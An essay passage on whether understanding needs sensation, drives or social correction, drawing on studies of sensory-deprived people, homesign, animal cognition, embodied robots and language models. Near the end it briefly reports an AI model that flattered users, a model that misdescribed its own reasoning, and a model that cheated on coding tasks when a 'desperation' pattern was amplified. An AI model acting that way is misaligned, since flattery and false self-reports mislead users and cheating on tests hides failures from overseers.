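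Another approach is to dull the pain of people who normally feel it. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* (2021) reports a study in which researchers put a fake painkilling gel on the right hands of 45 volunteers. The gel reduced the volunteers' pain in that hand, and the researchers predicted that they would then feel less empathy for people with injured right hands. They found no such effect in the volunteers' reports or brain activity. This is only weak evidence about the robot, though, because all the volunteers could remember being hurt.

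The patients don't always think they fully understand the word "pain". Paul, who appears in Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes*, has never felt pain and says it is hard to understand without feeling it. He obviously knows enough to say what he is missing. People disagree about whether the missing part belongs to the meaning of "pain" or is just an experience he hasn't had. This is the old disagreement about whether understanding must be conscious, and patients' ratings of how much a mosquito bite hurts won't resolve it.

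### A woman born without a sense of touch

Kim, an American woman in her forties, has never felt touch, temperature or pain on her skin. With her eyes closed, she can't tell where her arms and legs are. In a home economics class at school, she picked up a pizza pan straight from the oven and only realised something had happened when she saw the blisters hours later. She has a law degree, and Mason, Reder and colleagues (2024), in *Congenital absence of touch does not preclude normal cognitive and socioemotional development*, found that she had above-average intelligence and an exceptionally good knowledge of words. They also found some feeling inside her mouth, so the loss isn't quite total.

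Phillips, Grenoble and Mason (2023) used Kim's case in *The unembodied metaphor* to test the theory that people understand a phrase like "a rough day" by reviving memories of rough surfaces. Kim has no such memories. She read short stories and chose one of four expressions to finish each. In one story, a woman talks a car dealer down by five thousand dollars, and the correct ending is that she "drove a hard bargain". Kim got 29 of the 30 touch expressions right, while 24 friends and relatives averaged 28.3 and 26 attentive strangers recruited online averaged 28.0. She also used touch words correctly, both literally and figuratively, in almost six hours of recorded conversation.

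So reviving memories of touch can't be necessary for using these expressions. But the test was easy, and nearly everyone came close to full marks, so it couldn't have detected a subtle difference. Idioms are also a poor guide to literal meaning, since you can know what a hard bargain is without thinking about hard surfaces.

Kim got nine out of ten of the taste expressions right, including ones like "a bitter pill to swallow". Yet Mason and colleagues report that at 35 she said she didn't know what "sweet" and "salty" meant. When they put strips of different flavours on her tongue, she could identify hardly any of them. With these words she is a little like Searle in his room, since her answers are as good as anybody's but she says she doesn't understand. But she understands the rest of the sentence, and she knows that sweetness is a taste and that other people enjoy it, which is a lot more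 than Searle knows about his Chinese symbols.

She doesn't say the same about "hard", perhaps because she can judge hardness another way, by knocking on things and listening. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) calls properties like this "remappable", meaning that people usually learn them through one sense but can learn them through another, as a blind person learns shapes by touch. Sweetness is difficult or impossible to remap. If that explains the difference, lacking one sense often does little harm because other senses can provide the same information, and the bare robot has no other senses.

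Kim also relies on other people. She assumed that grits, the American maize porridge, must be gritty, until her mother told her that cooked grits aren't (Wood, 2023, *Can You Describe a Sensation Without Feeling It First?*). "My definitions come strictly from what other people have told me," she said of words like "soft" and "coarse". Someone who thinks that understanding needs a social life can cite her case, because talk made up for the missing sensations. A functionalist can cite it too, since on that view it doesn't matter how she acquired the right organisation. Kim also cares about what happens to her, since she worries that her appendix might burst without her feeling it, so her case doesn't support the idea that someone could understand without caring about anything.

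### Words for seeing in people born blind

Kim is one person, but in 2019 Marina Bedny and colleagues asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to judge how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. Some verbs were about looking, like "peek" and "stare", and others were about light, like "sparkle" and "glow". The two groups' judgments of these visual verbs were indistinguishable. Both groups sorted words for looking by how long and how intense the look was, and words for light partly by whether the light was steady.

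*Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025) cites this result along with brain imaging of blind adults. Their brains respond differently to "rainbow" than to "rain", which they can feel and hear, or to an abstract word like "freedom". So they don't seem to treat rainbows as just another abstract idea. Before the age of two, some blind children start using words for things they can't perceive.

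In another 2019 study from Bedny's laboratory, 20 blind people sorted animals by size, shape, texture and colour. They largely agreed with sighted people except about colour. If blind people learned about appearances by remembering what others say, we would expect them to agree about colour too, because sighted people find it easiest to put into words. The blind participants seemed to work out appearances from what else they knew about the animals, for example that a bat has the skin of a mammal and the shape of a bird.

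A later study from the same laboratory found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but just as good at explaining colour. Both groups inferred that two bananas from the same place probably match in colour and that two cars may well differ, and they gave similar reasons. The blind people's knowledge of colour facts was patchy, but they had a sound understanding of what colours are for and why things have them. This is nearly the reverse of John Locke's view that a blind person could only memorise facts about colour without understanding it.

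This evidence supports functionalism and theories on which a word gets its meaning from its connections with other words, and it counts against the view that a word means nothing to a person who has never had the matching sensation. *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects* (2012) adds that sighted people constantly rely on second-hand knowledge, and that nobody needs to have seen a dragon to understand the word. But we explain dragons using animals, wings and fire, which are things we have seen or felt. Blind people also have relevant experience, since they have felt the sun on their faces and walked into things that other people could see. In Harnad's terms, they have plenty of grounded words from which to build the meaning of "sparkle", so they don't show that a system could start with no grounded words.

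### Babies who heard Mandarin

The best-known experiment on the role of social contact in learning is by Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu (2003). They studied American babies at nine months, when babies are losing the ability to hear distinctions their own language doesn't use. Over about four weeks, sixteen babies had twelve 25-minute play sessions with Mandarin speakers, who read to them and showed them toys. Another sixteen had the same sessions in English. Afterwards, the Mandarin group could tell apart two Mandarin consonants that English doesn't distinguish. They did better than the English group and about as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard Mandarin all their lives.

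The researchers then presented the same speakers and material to other babies on a screen or through a loudspeaker. These babies heard as much Mandarin as the first group but learnt nothing measurable, so hearing the language wasn't enough.

This finding is too narrow to prove that language needs company, though people often cite it as proof. The babies learnt to hear a difference between two sounds, not what any word meant. It also isn't clear what the recordings lacked. A live speaker holds up a toy when the baby is looking and waits for a response, and babies may just pay more attention to someone who does this. In 2014 Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff tested 36 two-year-olds on new verbs. The children learnt from a person responding to them on a video call about as well as from a person in the room, but not from a recording of someone talking to another child.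 In 2018 Sarah Lytle, Adrian Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl found signs that nine-month-olds could learn Mandarin sounds from videos if another baby was watching with them.

Other people seem to help babies learn, partly by responding to them and partly by keeping them interested. That makes their company a cause of human understanding, but not necessarily part of it. Adults can learn quite a lot of Italian from recordings. A model doesn't need to be kept interested, so engineers have been able to train one on recordings of a single child's life.

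### Languages that children made for themselves

Most deaf children have hearing parents, and some grow up without meeting anyone who signs. These children make up their own gestures, which researchers call homesign. Susan Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander (1998) compared four such children in the United States with four in Taiwan. All eight joined gestures into something like sentences, and they tended to use the same order, such as a gesture for an apple before the gesture for eating it. The children's sentences had more in common with one another than with their own mothers' gestures.

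This is a problem for anyone who thinks that people must learn the rules for a sign from a community that already has them. Nobody trained these children to put the apple first. They resemble Ayer's castaway, who invents names for the plants on his island, except that homesigners have families. A mother who fetches the apple shows that she has understood, and a child whose mother fetches the wrong thing will probably try again. Winch could say that such a family is already a small society with its own practice, but his account would then require much less than the upbringing most of us had.

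Homesign seems to have limits. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) worked with four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had jobs and handled money but had never learnt a conventional language. When they used their fingers to show how many things they had seen, they were reliable up to three but only roughly right beyond that. Someone who had seen six objects might hold up five or seven fingers. They lived among people who counted every day, but nobody had taught them to recite number words while pointing at things, and apparently people don't come up with that by themselves.

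That is the best evidence here for the social view, because it concerns what the adults could grasp and not just how fast they learnt. It fits the idea that a word like "seventeen" belongs to a practice and doesn't develop from a natural cry. But the adults lacked a counting routine, which a programmer can write in a few lines. Even if people can get that routine only from a community, the bare robot could have it from the start.

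Nicaragua also shows what happens when homesigners meet. Deaf people there had little contact with one another until the late 1970s, when a school in Managua began to bring deaf children together. The teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish, without much success, but the children pooled their gestures on the buses and in the playground. Younger children picked these up and made them more systematic, and within a few years there was a new language, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language.

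Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek (2004) documented one of the changes. They showed a cartoon to ten deaf signers from each of three generations of pupils, and to ten hearing Spanish speakers. In one scene, a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball rolls down a hill. The hearing people mostly showed the rolling and the descent in a single hand movement, and the oldest signers often did too. Signers who had joined the school later tended to make one sign for rolling and then another for going down. Separate signs are more useful because a signer can also combine "roll" with "up", or "walk" with "down".

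No adult taught the children to do this, and no single child had done it at home. With nobody to copy, the children as a group produced new standards for signing, which is consistent with the view that standards of correctness can come from social interaction. Such standards may also have other sources, since the homesigners already had some word order before there was any group.

### Beliefs without language

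Davidson held that only creatures with language have beliefs, and his triangle of two speakers and an object was meant to explain why. If he was right, no amount of instinct would give a robot a single belief unless it could also communicate. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, sets out his main argument like this:

1. Anything that has beliefs has a concept of belief.
2. Anything that has a concept of belief has language.
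3. Therefore anything that has beliefs has language.

She objects that "a concept of belief" can mean several things, and that on each meaning one of the premises is false or at least unsupported. On the weakest meaning, having the concept is understanding that the world can differ from how you take it to be. Davidson himself said that being surprised is a sign of this understanding, so researchers can test for it by looking for surprise.

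Researchers test babies' expectations by measuring how long they look at something. In 1992 Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, hid it behind a screen and then put a second toy behind the screen. When the screen dropped, the babies looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. A 2017 analysis by Christodoulou, Lac and Moore pooled the many attempts to repeat this experiment and found that the effect was real on average, though not large. Roskies says that monkeys, which never learn to speak, also look longer when something defies their expectations.

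If looking longer is surprise, and surprise is enough for having a concept of belief, the second premise is false. But then having that concept takes very little. On Roskies's account, the baby forms an image of what is behind the screen, compares it with what appears, and trusts its eyes over the image. A robot with a camera could do all of that. Davidson's supporters will probably answer that a mismatch of this kind isn't yet the thought "I was wrong", but his own remark about surprise makes that answer awkward for them.

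The evidence from chimpanzees is harder to explain away. In a study by Brian Hare and colleagues (2000), a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one could both reach some food, and the low-ranking one went for it mainly when the dominant one couldn't see it. (Roskies calls the animals rhesus monkeys, but they were chimpanzees.) This suggests that chimpanzees keep track of what others have seen, though perhaps they have only learnt that taking food in a rival's line of sight leads to trouble.

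A 2025 study by Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues bears more directly on error. Chimpanzees in a Ugandan sanctuary got a clue, such as a rattle, about which box held food, and then chose a box. They then got a second clue pointing to another box and could choose again. They tended to switch when the second clue was better than the first and to stay when it was worse. They also took account of finding out that a clue was worthless, for example when the rattle turned out to come from a stone. An animal that drops a conclusion because it has found the reason for it to be bad is doing much of what Davidson thought only speakers could do. He could still insist that the chimpanzees changed their choice without changing a belief, but he would need a reason other than their lack of language.

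The most demanding meaning of "a concept of belief" is the ability to see that someone else has a false one. Children usually pass tests of this at about four, when they have been talking for two years. Nobody doubts that a three-year-old who says the ball is under the bed has beliefs, so on this meaning the first premise fails. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) reported that even fifteen-month-olds expect a person to look for a toy where she last saw it, even if it has since moved. Other researchers have had mixed success in replicating such results. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tracked the eyes of forty apes watching films in which a person searched for someone who had moved while the searcher was away. The apes tended to look towards the wrong place before the searcher went there. Roskies did not have this result a year earlier, when she wrote that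 there was no compelling evidence that animals attribute beliefs to others.

A study of signers in Managua gives Davidson some support. Pyers and Senghas (2009) gave a false-belief test that needed very little language to eight of the oldest signers and ten younger ones. The older signers, who were in their twenties, did worse. Their version of the language had few signs for thinking and knowing. Two years later they had learned more of these signs and did better on the test. For people, then, the idea of a false belief seems to come partly from talking about minds with others. But the older signers already knew where they lived and who their friends were before they had that idea.

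## Evidence from robots and language models

Engineers can give a learning machine a body without drives, or drives without a social life, which nobody can do with a person. They have taught robots a few words. They have also built language models, which have no body and no childhood but have learnt from an enormous amount of human writing. The language models talk far better than the robots. So a machine evidently doesn't need a body or an upbringing to talk well, but it might still need them to understand what it says.

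### A robot dog with a teacher

Turing suggested teaching a machine English by pointing at things and naming them. Kaplan and Steels (2000), in *AIBO's first words*, tried this with AIBO, a robot dog sold by Sony as a pet. A person held up one of three toys, such as a red ball, and said its name. The robot repeated the word so the person could correct it if it had misheard. Later the person asked what a toy was and said "yes" or "no" to the robot's guess. The robot stored views of each toy and named a new view by finding the most similar stored one.

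For comparison, Kaplan and Steels gave a program pictures of the toys without names. It sorted the pictures by how alike they looked, but its groups didn't match the toys. The robot often saw only part of a toy, and the light kept changing, so two views of the ball could look less alike than a view of the ball and a view of something else. The robot with a teacher could learn which views belonged together.

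This seems to support the view that understanding needs a social life, but the program lacked both a person and the names. The robot might have learned just as well from a folder of labelled photographs. Calling all these views "ball" is partly a convention of English, so the information had to come from people, but they could have supplied it in a file.

### Forty commands for a robot arm

Someone who understands "push the ball" and "the red truck" can also understand "push the truck", even if she has never heard it. Linguists call this ability to recombine familiar parts compositionality. In *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (2024), Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues tested whether a network could acquire it from a few examples. *Science Robotics* published the study in 2025.

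The researchers programmed a robot arm to grasp, move and stack blocks of five colours. They recorded 400 of these movements, ten for each of forty commands such as "move green left" and "put red on blue". For each recording, the network received the video, the arm's joint angles and the command, and learnt to predict all three.

The network represents each command as a list of ten numbers. Training pushes the part that handles movement and the part that handles words toward using the same list. Given a command, the network searches for internal numbers that would produce those words, and these numbers also produce a plan for moving the arm. Given an observed movement, it can also find the command that fits.

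The researchers left some commands out of the training and tested the network on those. They also repeated the experiment with fewer colours and actions. The table gives the percentage of untaught commands that the network correctly identified from watching the movement.

| Possible commands | Most taught | Fewer taught | Fewest taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 71% (32 taught) | 68% (24 taught) | 52% (16 taught) |
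| 30 | 62% (24 taught) | 60% (18 taught) | 48% (12 taught) |
| 15 | 62% (12 taught) | 59% (9 taught) | 46% (6 taught) |
| 9 | 59% (7 taught) | 56% (6 taught) | 41% (3 taught) |

After learning 32 commands, the network scored 71 per cent on new combinations, almost as high as the 72.5 per cent it scored on learnt commands with the blocks in new positions. The researchers think noisy video caused many of the errors.

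The researchers also examined the ten numbers the network used to represent each command. For every colour, the commands formed much the same pattern, with stacking on one side, moving on the other and grasping in between. The network represented similar movements by similar numbers, so what it learnt about movement had shaped how it represented the words. The pattern was less regular in networks that had learnt from fewer colours and actions.

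Functionalists will like this result because the network has some of the organisation that a speaker needs. But the network has less of a body than the description suggests. It learnt from recordings of another program moving the arm, and the researchers judged the movements it planned without having the arm carry them out. They say an error of one pixel could put the gripper several centimetres off. They also call the absence of any other agent a major limitation.

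In *New, embodied AI reveals how robots and toddlers learn to understand*, the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, where the researchers work, suggests that the word "suffering" would carry more emotional weight for a network like this than for a language model, because the network learns meanings through embodied experience. The experiment does not support this, because its vocabulary consisted of words for colours and movements, and nothing in the recordings was good or bad for the arm.

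### Simulated robots with a drive to explore

The same laboratory later gave robots something more like a drive. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) simulated robots, each with two wheels, an arm, a tiny camera and sixteen touch sensors. The robots received commands such as "push left the red pillar", made from six verbs, six colours and five shapes. They practised 60 of the 180 possible commands.

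At each step, the robot's score was roughly

*r* + *ηD* + *αH*.

Here *r* is a reward for doing what the command says. *D* measures how much the robot's latest observation changes its internal estimate of what is going on, so it is large when something unexpected happens. *H* measures how random the robot's movements are, and *η* and *α* set how much *D* and *H* count. The researchers call *D* curiosity because it rewards the robot for trying things whose results it can't yet predict.

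A simulated tutor also told the robot what it had done, even if this wasn't what the command had asked for. If the robot was supposed to push a red pillar but went up to a green cone, the tutor said it was near the green cone. Robots without curiosity did worst. The best ones were curious about the tutor's words as well as what they saw and touched. After 60,000 rounds of training, they carried out 85 per cent of the commands they had never practised. With only four verbs, four colours and three shapes, they carried out about 25 per cent.

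The robots made some of the mistakes that children make. English-speaking children often say "went" correctly, then switch to "goed" when they learn the past-tense rule, and later return to "went". Tinker and colleagues created a similar exception by swapping the meanings of two commands. Seven of the ten robots got better at these two commands, then worse, then better again. Some never mastered them, and the final success rates ranged from 15 to 90 per cent.

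These results make it more plausible that a drive and a tutor help a learner get a lot out of a few examples. But the simulation has only a very simple form of each. The robot's curiosity is a term in a score, and no part of the simulation can injure the robot or wear it out, so it has less at stake than the soft robots that Man and Damasio proposed. The robot also can't reply to the tutor. Tinker and colleagues suggest that a future version might say "Tell me how to do it" when it gets stuck. That would bring it closer to the robot raised among people, although a programmer could also build in the question.

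### Learning by predicting the next word

Language models learn very differently. A model reads a piece of text, such as "Careful, the handle is still", and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If the next word is "hot", training adjusts the model to make "hot" a little more likely in that position. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. The error is about 0.7 if the model gave "hot" a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave "hot" one chance in a hundred.

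An algorithm then works backwards through the network, calculates how much each of its numbers contributed to the error, and changes them all slightly. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. They don't program in the fact that handles get hot, but the model will predict badly if its numbers don't somehow reflect this fact.

Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022) argue in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?* that we can explain everything an AI system does without supposing that it understands anything. A learning algorithm can find a series of steps that solves a problem, and the machine can follow them without grasping what the problem is about.

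A robot or language model's success at a task doesn't prove that it understands anything. But explaining that success without mentioning understanding doesn't rule understanding out, because the explanation may describe understanding at a lower level, as an account of a person's neurons might.

The text that language models learn from includes a lot of social interaction. People use it to warn each other about hot pans, argue about what a promise commits them to, and complain that someone has used a word wrongly. A model can learn from millions of these corrections, although none of them was addressed to it.

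### Whether human ratings are social correction

After this first stage, developers usually adjust a model using people's opinions of its answers. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described an influential version of this method in 2022. About forty contractors wrote examples of good answers, and a model learnt to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learnt to predict these rankings by scoring each answer.

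The reward model estimates the probability that a person would prefer one answer to another as 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the first answer's score minus the second's. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. Finally, the developers trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Raters preferred the resulting model's answers to those of an unadjusted model more than a hundred times its size.

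Gardavski (2022), in *Wittgenstein and LaMDA*, offers a standard for social correction. He follows Wittgenstein in thinking that the members of a community judge whether someone has used a word correctly by reacting to what she says. He thinks chatbots fail this standard because they follow rigid rules laid down in advance. That is a poor description of a model trained on ratings, because the raters' reactions change the numbers that determine its later output, much as a teacher's reactions change a pupil.

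Unlike Sam in his kitchen, raters don't rely on the answers they are given. The model also can't ask a rater why she preferred the other answer. In the final stage of training, its scores come mostly from the reward model, which doesn't rely on the answers either.

These differences can affect what a model learns. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up given within ten seconds of a reply can't reflect what happened afterwards. Children also learn to please adults, but a friend who takes bad advice will usually find out and complain.

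Ordinary conversation with a model is closer to social correction. If a user writes "No, I meant the other pan", the model can apologise and change its advice, and the user may then follow it. But the numbers in the network usually stay the same, so the next person has to make the same correction. Ratings have a lasting effect, but nobody is relying on the answers being rated. A child is corrected by people who are relying on its answer, and the correction has a lasting effect.

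### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no system can learn meaning from text alone. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at spotting patterns, and it learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place.

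For a while this works. When the remaining islander reports that she has built a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can send back the kind of congratulations her friend used to send. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller say that the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. They put a similar request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its answers were no help either.

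In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus that has learnt language only by intercepting two people's messages can't help one of them fend off a bear. A current model can give sensible advice, having learnt from a vast number of writers, many of whom wrote about bears, so this request no longer distinguishes people from models. But better advice doesn't refute Bender and Koller's more basic claim that meaning connects words with something outside language that a speaker wants to communicate, and that a system can't learn this connection from words alone.

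The octopus is like Winch's clerk, who knows how often Chinese words occur together. But it has also counted things, eaten things and hidden from things, so it might find some familiar patterns in the messages. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* says Searle's man might do the same. A language model has no such experience, so it is a purer case of learning from text than the octopus is.

### Can training connect a model with the world?

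In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask what could make a model's internal states about things in the world. This is the symbol grounding problem again, except that a model works with long lists of numbers, or vectors, instead of symbols. They think it can be solved without a camera or limbs, if two conditions hold:

1. The model's state carries information about something in the world.
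2. The state has come through a process of selection that gave it the job of carrying that information.

The second condition comes from the kind of theory that Millikan defends, with training in place of natural selection. Suppose some state in a model varies with the melting point of the metal a text is about. Raters mark down answers that say lead melts at 1,000°C, so training tends to keep the settings that make this state match the metal's actual melting point. Mollo and Millière would say that the state has the function of representing melting points, and that it misrepresents them when it fails to match.

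One objection is that the raters reward answers they believe, which may be false. If they all thought that lead melts at 1,000°C, training would favour that answer, so the state's function may be only to track the raters' opinions. But a child who picks up her parents' mistake about lead has a false belief about lead, not about her parents. This reply works only if the raters' opinions generally depend on the facts, as they do when raters look things up.

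This theory also bears on the copied robot, because everyone who talks to a chatbot is talking to a copy of a set of numbers that a company trained once. If each machine needed its own training to be about anything, these copies would not be about anything, even if the original was. Mollo and Millière's theory doesn't imply this, since a copy can inherit a job from what it copies, as a new heart does from earlier hearts.

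Their claim is also modest. A state can be about lead even if no one knows how it feels to drop a lead pipe on their foot. People who think understanding needs instinct can accept the whole theory and still say that being about the right things is only part of understanding.

### Learning from one child's recordings

Another way to connect words with things is to show a model what people are talking about. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained one on recordings from a head-mounted camera that a child wore on and off between the ages of six months and about two years. The 61 hours of video covered roughly one per cent of the child's waking hours and contained about 600,000 images and 37,500 utterances, mostly addressed to the child.

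The model had one network for images and another for words, and each turned its input into a list of numbers. Training made the lists for an image and an utterance more alike if the two came from the same moment, and less alike if they didn't. So if people often said "ball" when a ball was in view, the lists for the word and the sight of a ball gradually became more alike. When the researchers gave the model a word and four pictures from the child's recordings, it chose the right picture 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It did worse with photographs of objects on plain backgrounds, at about 35 per cent.

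Later work suggests that this child wasn't a special case. In 2025 Vong and Brenden Lake used a program to transcribe the speech in more than 500 hours of recordings from three children. Networks trained on each child's recordings learnt to match words with objects, though what they learnt varied from child to child. The same year, Xueyi Ke and colleagues found that the original model could distinguish some kinds of object whose names it hadn't learnt.

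Unlike the babies in Kuhl's experiment, this model could learn from recordings alone, so a machine can learn some links between words and things without anyone responding to it. But the model benefited from the child's social life, which shaped the recordings. The adults talked about what the child was holding, and the child looked at what they showed it.

A model can learn "ball" from camera recordings more easily than "hot". The camera may record a pan, a hand jerking back and somebody shouting, and the model could learn to associate "hot" with all three. But the camera can't record the heat that the person is shouting about.

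### Harnad and the crib notes

In 1990 Harnad hoped neural networks could help connect symbols with the world. He doesn't think language models have done it. In *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, a 2026 dialogue with two of them that he published on his blog, he says they "cheat". The people who wrote the models' training text had seen and handled the things they wrote about. He thinks they work from "crib notes" on what these people said, and that the structure of so much language lets the models do a great deal.

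He is as confident that the models feel nothing as he is that people and most animals do feel, though he admits he can't prove either. He bases this confidence on empathy, which he thinks can be wrong. As a boy, he says, he couldn't bear to throw away his sweet wrappers. He thinks other people believe that chatbots feel because, until now, anything that could hold a conversation was human, so evolution gave us no protection against being fooled.

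Claude, one of the two models, objected that if our sense of what has feelings evolved in a world without chatbots, Harnad's own sense that they feel nothing may be unreliable too. Harnad, who has been writing about the subject for decades, replied that he was tempted not to contest this, and then went back to the crib notes. The objection is a good one and identifies a weak point in his views.

Models also do well on more formal tests. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 on a version of Turing's game in which each interrogator talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, interrogators judged that it, and not the real person, was the human 73 per cent of the time.

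Results like these count against predictions that machines would never manage such things, including some of Dreyfus's and Friedland's. But even better results wouldn't decide between the four positions, which disagree even about a robot whose answers are perfect. Searle's thought experiment, for example, already assumes that the man in the room writes flawless Chinese. Functionalists ask how a machine produces its answers, Haugeland asks whether it cares about getting them right, and followers of Winch can say that the model has absorbed the record of a shared life without taking part in it.

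Harnad's explanation has a gap, though. A student relying on crib notes gets stuck when the question changes slightly. A model that can find a new objection to a new argument must therefore be doing more than copying from its notes. Whether that amounts to understanding depends partly on what is happening inside the model.

### What researchers find inside the models

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at some of its answers. They looked for patterns of activity in the model that go with particular ideas, then changed those patterns to see how the answers changed. In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A pattern for Texas became active, then one for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

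Block's machine couldn't do this, since it only looks up its answers. In Claude, the pattern for Texas helps produce the answer, and changing that pattern changes the answer in a sensible way. The researchers also asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used some of the same patterns for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, and combined them with others that determined the language of the answer. So at least some of its states correspond to ideas and not just to particular words.

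In a third test, the model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one estimating the total and the other working out that the last digit must be 5. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one. It had learnt how to add and how people explain adding, but the two weren't connected. People also give wrong accounts of how they think, but a model's claim to understand something is still weak evidence that it does, because it would have learnt to make such claims from us.

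Some later results are more encouraging. In another 2025 study, Lindsey inserted the pattern for an idea into a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the idea about one time in five. Sometimes it did so before the idea could have appeared in its writing, so it wasn't just reading its own answer. This suggests that a model's reports can occasionally depend on its internal states in the right way, though in this study they usually didn't.

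Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with lines of a fixed width. The model receives tokens of different lengths without being given their character counts. The researchers found that it tracks its position in the line using a series of internal states that lie along a curve. It compares this position with the line width to predict whether the next word will fit. When the researchers altered these states, the model broke lines in different places.

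The line is part of the text, so we can check whether the model's state matches the line's length without deciding whether text is connected with the world. So a system that receives only symbols can keep track of some real things, namely the symbols themselves. It doesn't follow that the system can keep track of a pan's heat, because the pan isn't made of text.

All these findings count against the idea that models only look up which words tend to go together. A functionalist would welcome them because they concern how one state leads to another. They would not persuade Searle, because the man in the room could calculate the Texas pattern by hand without knowing that it had anything to do with Texas.

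Work on emotions comes closer to what the robot is supposed to lack. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal patterns that correspond to emotions such as fear and desperation, though they didn't claim that it felt anything. The pattern for fear grew stronger as a user described taking larger doses of a painkiller. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model was more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly.

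A functionalist can say these patterns play part of the role that emotions play in us, since they respond to danger and affect what the model does. Someone who thinks understanding needs instinct will reply that the danger was to the user, who may die if he takes too many pills, while nothing will happen to the model.
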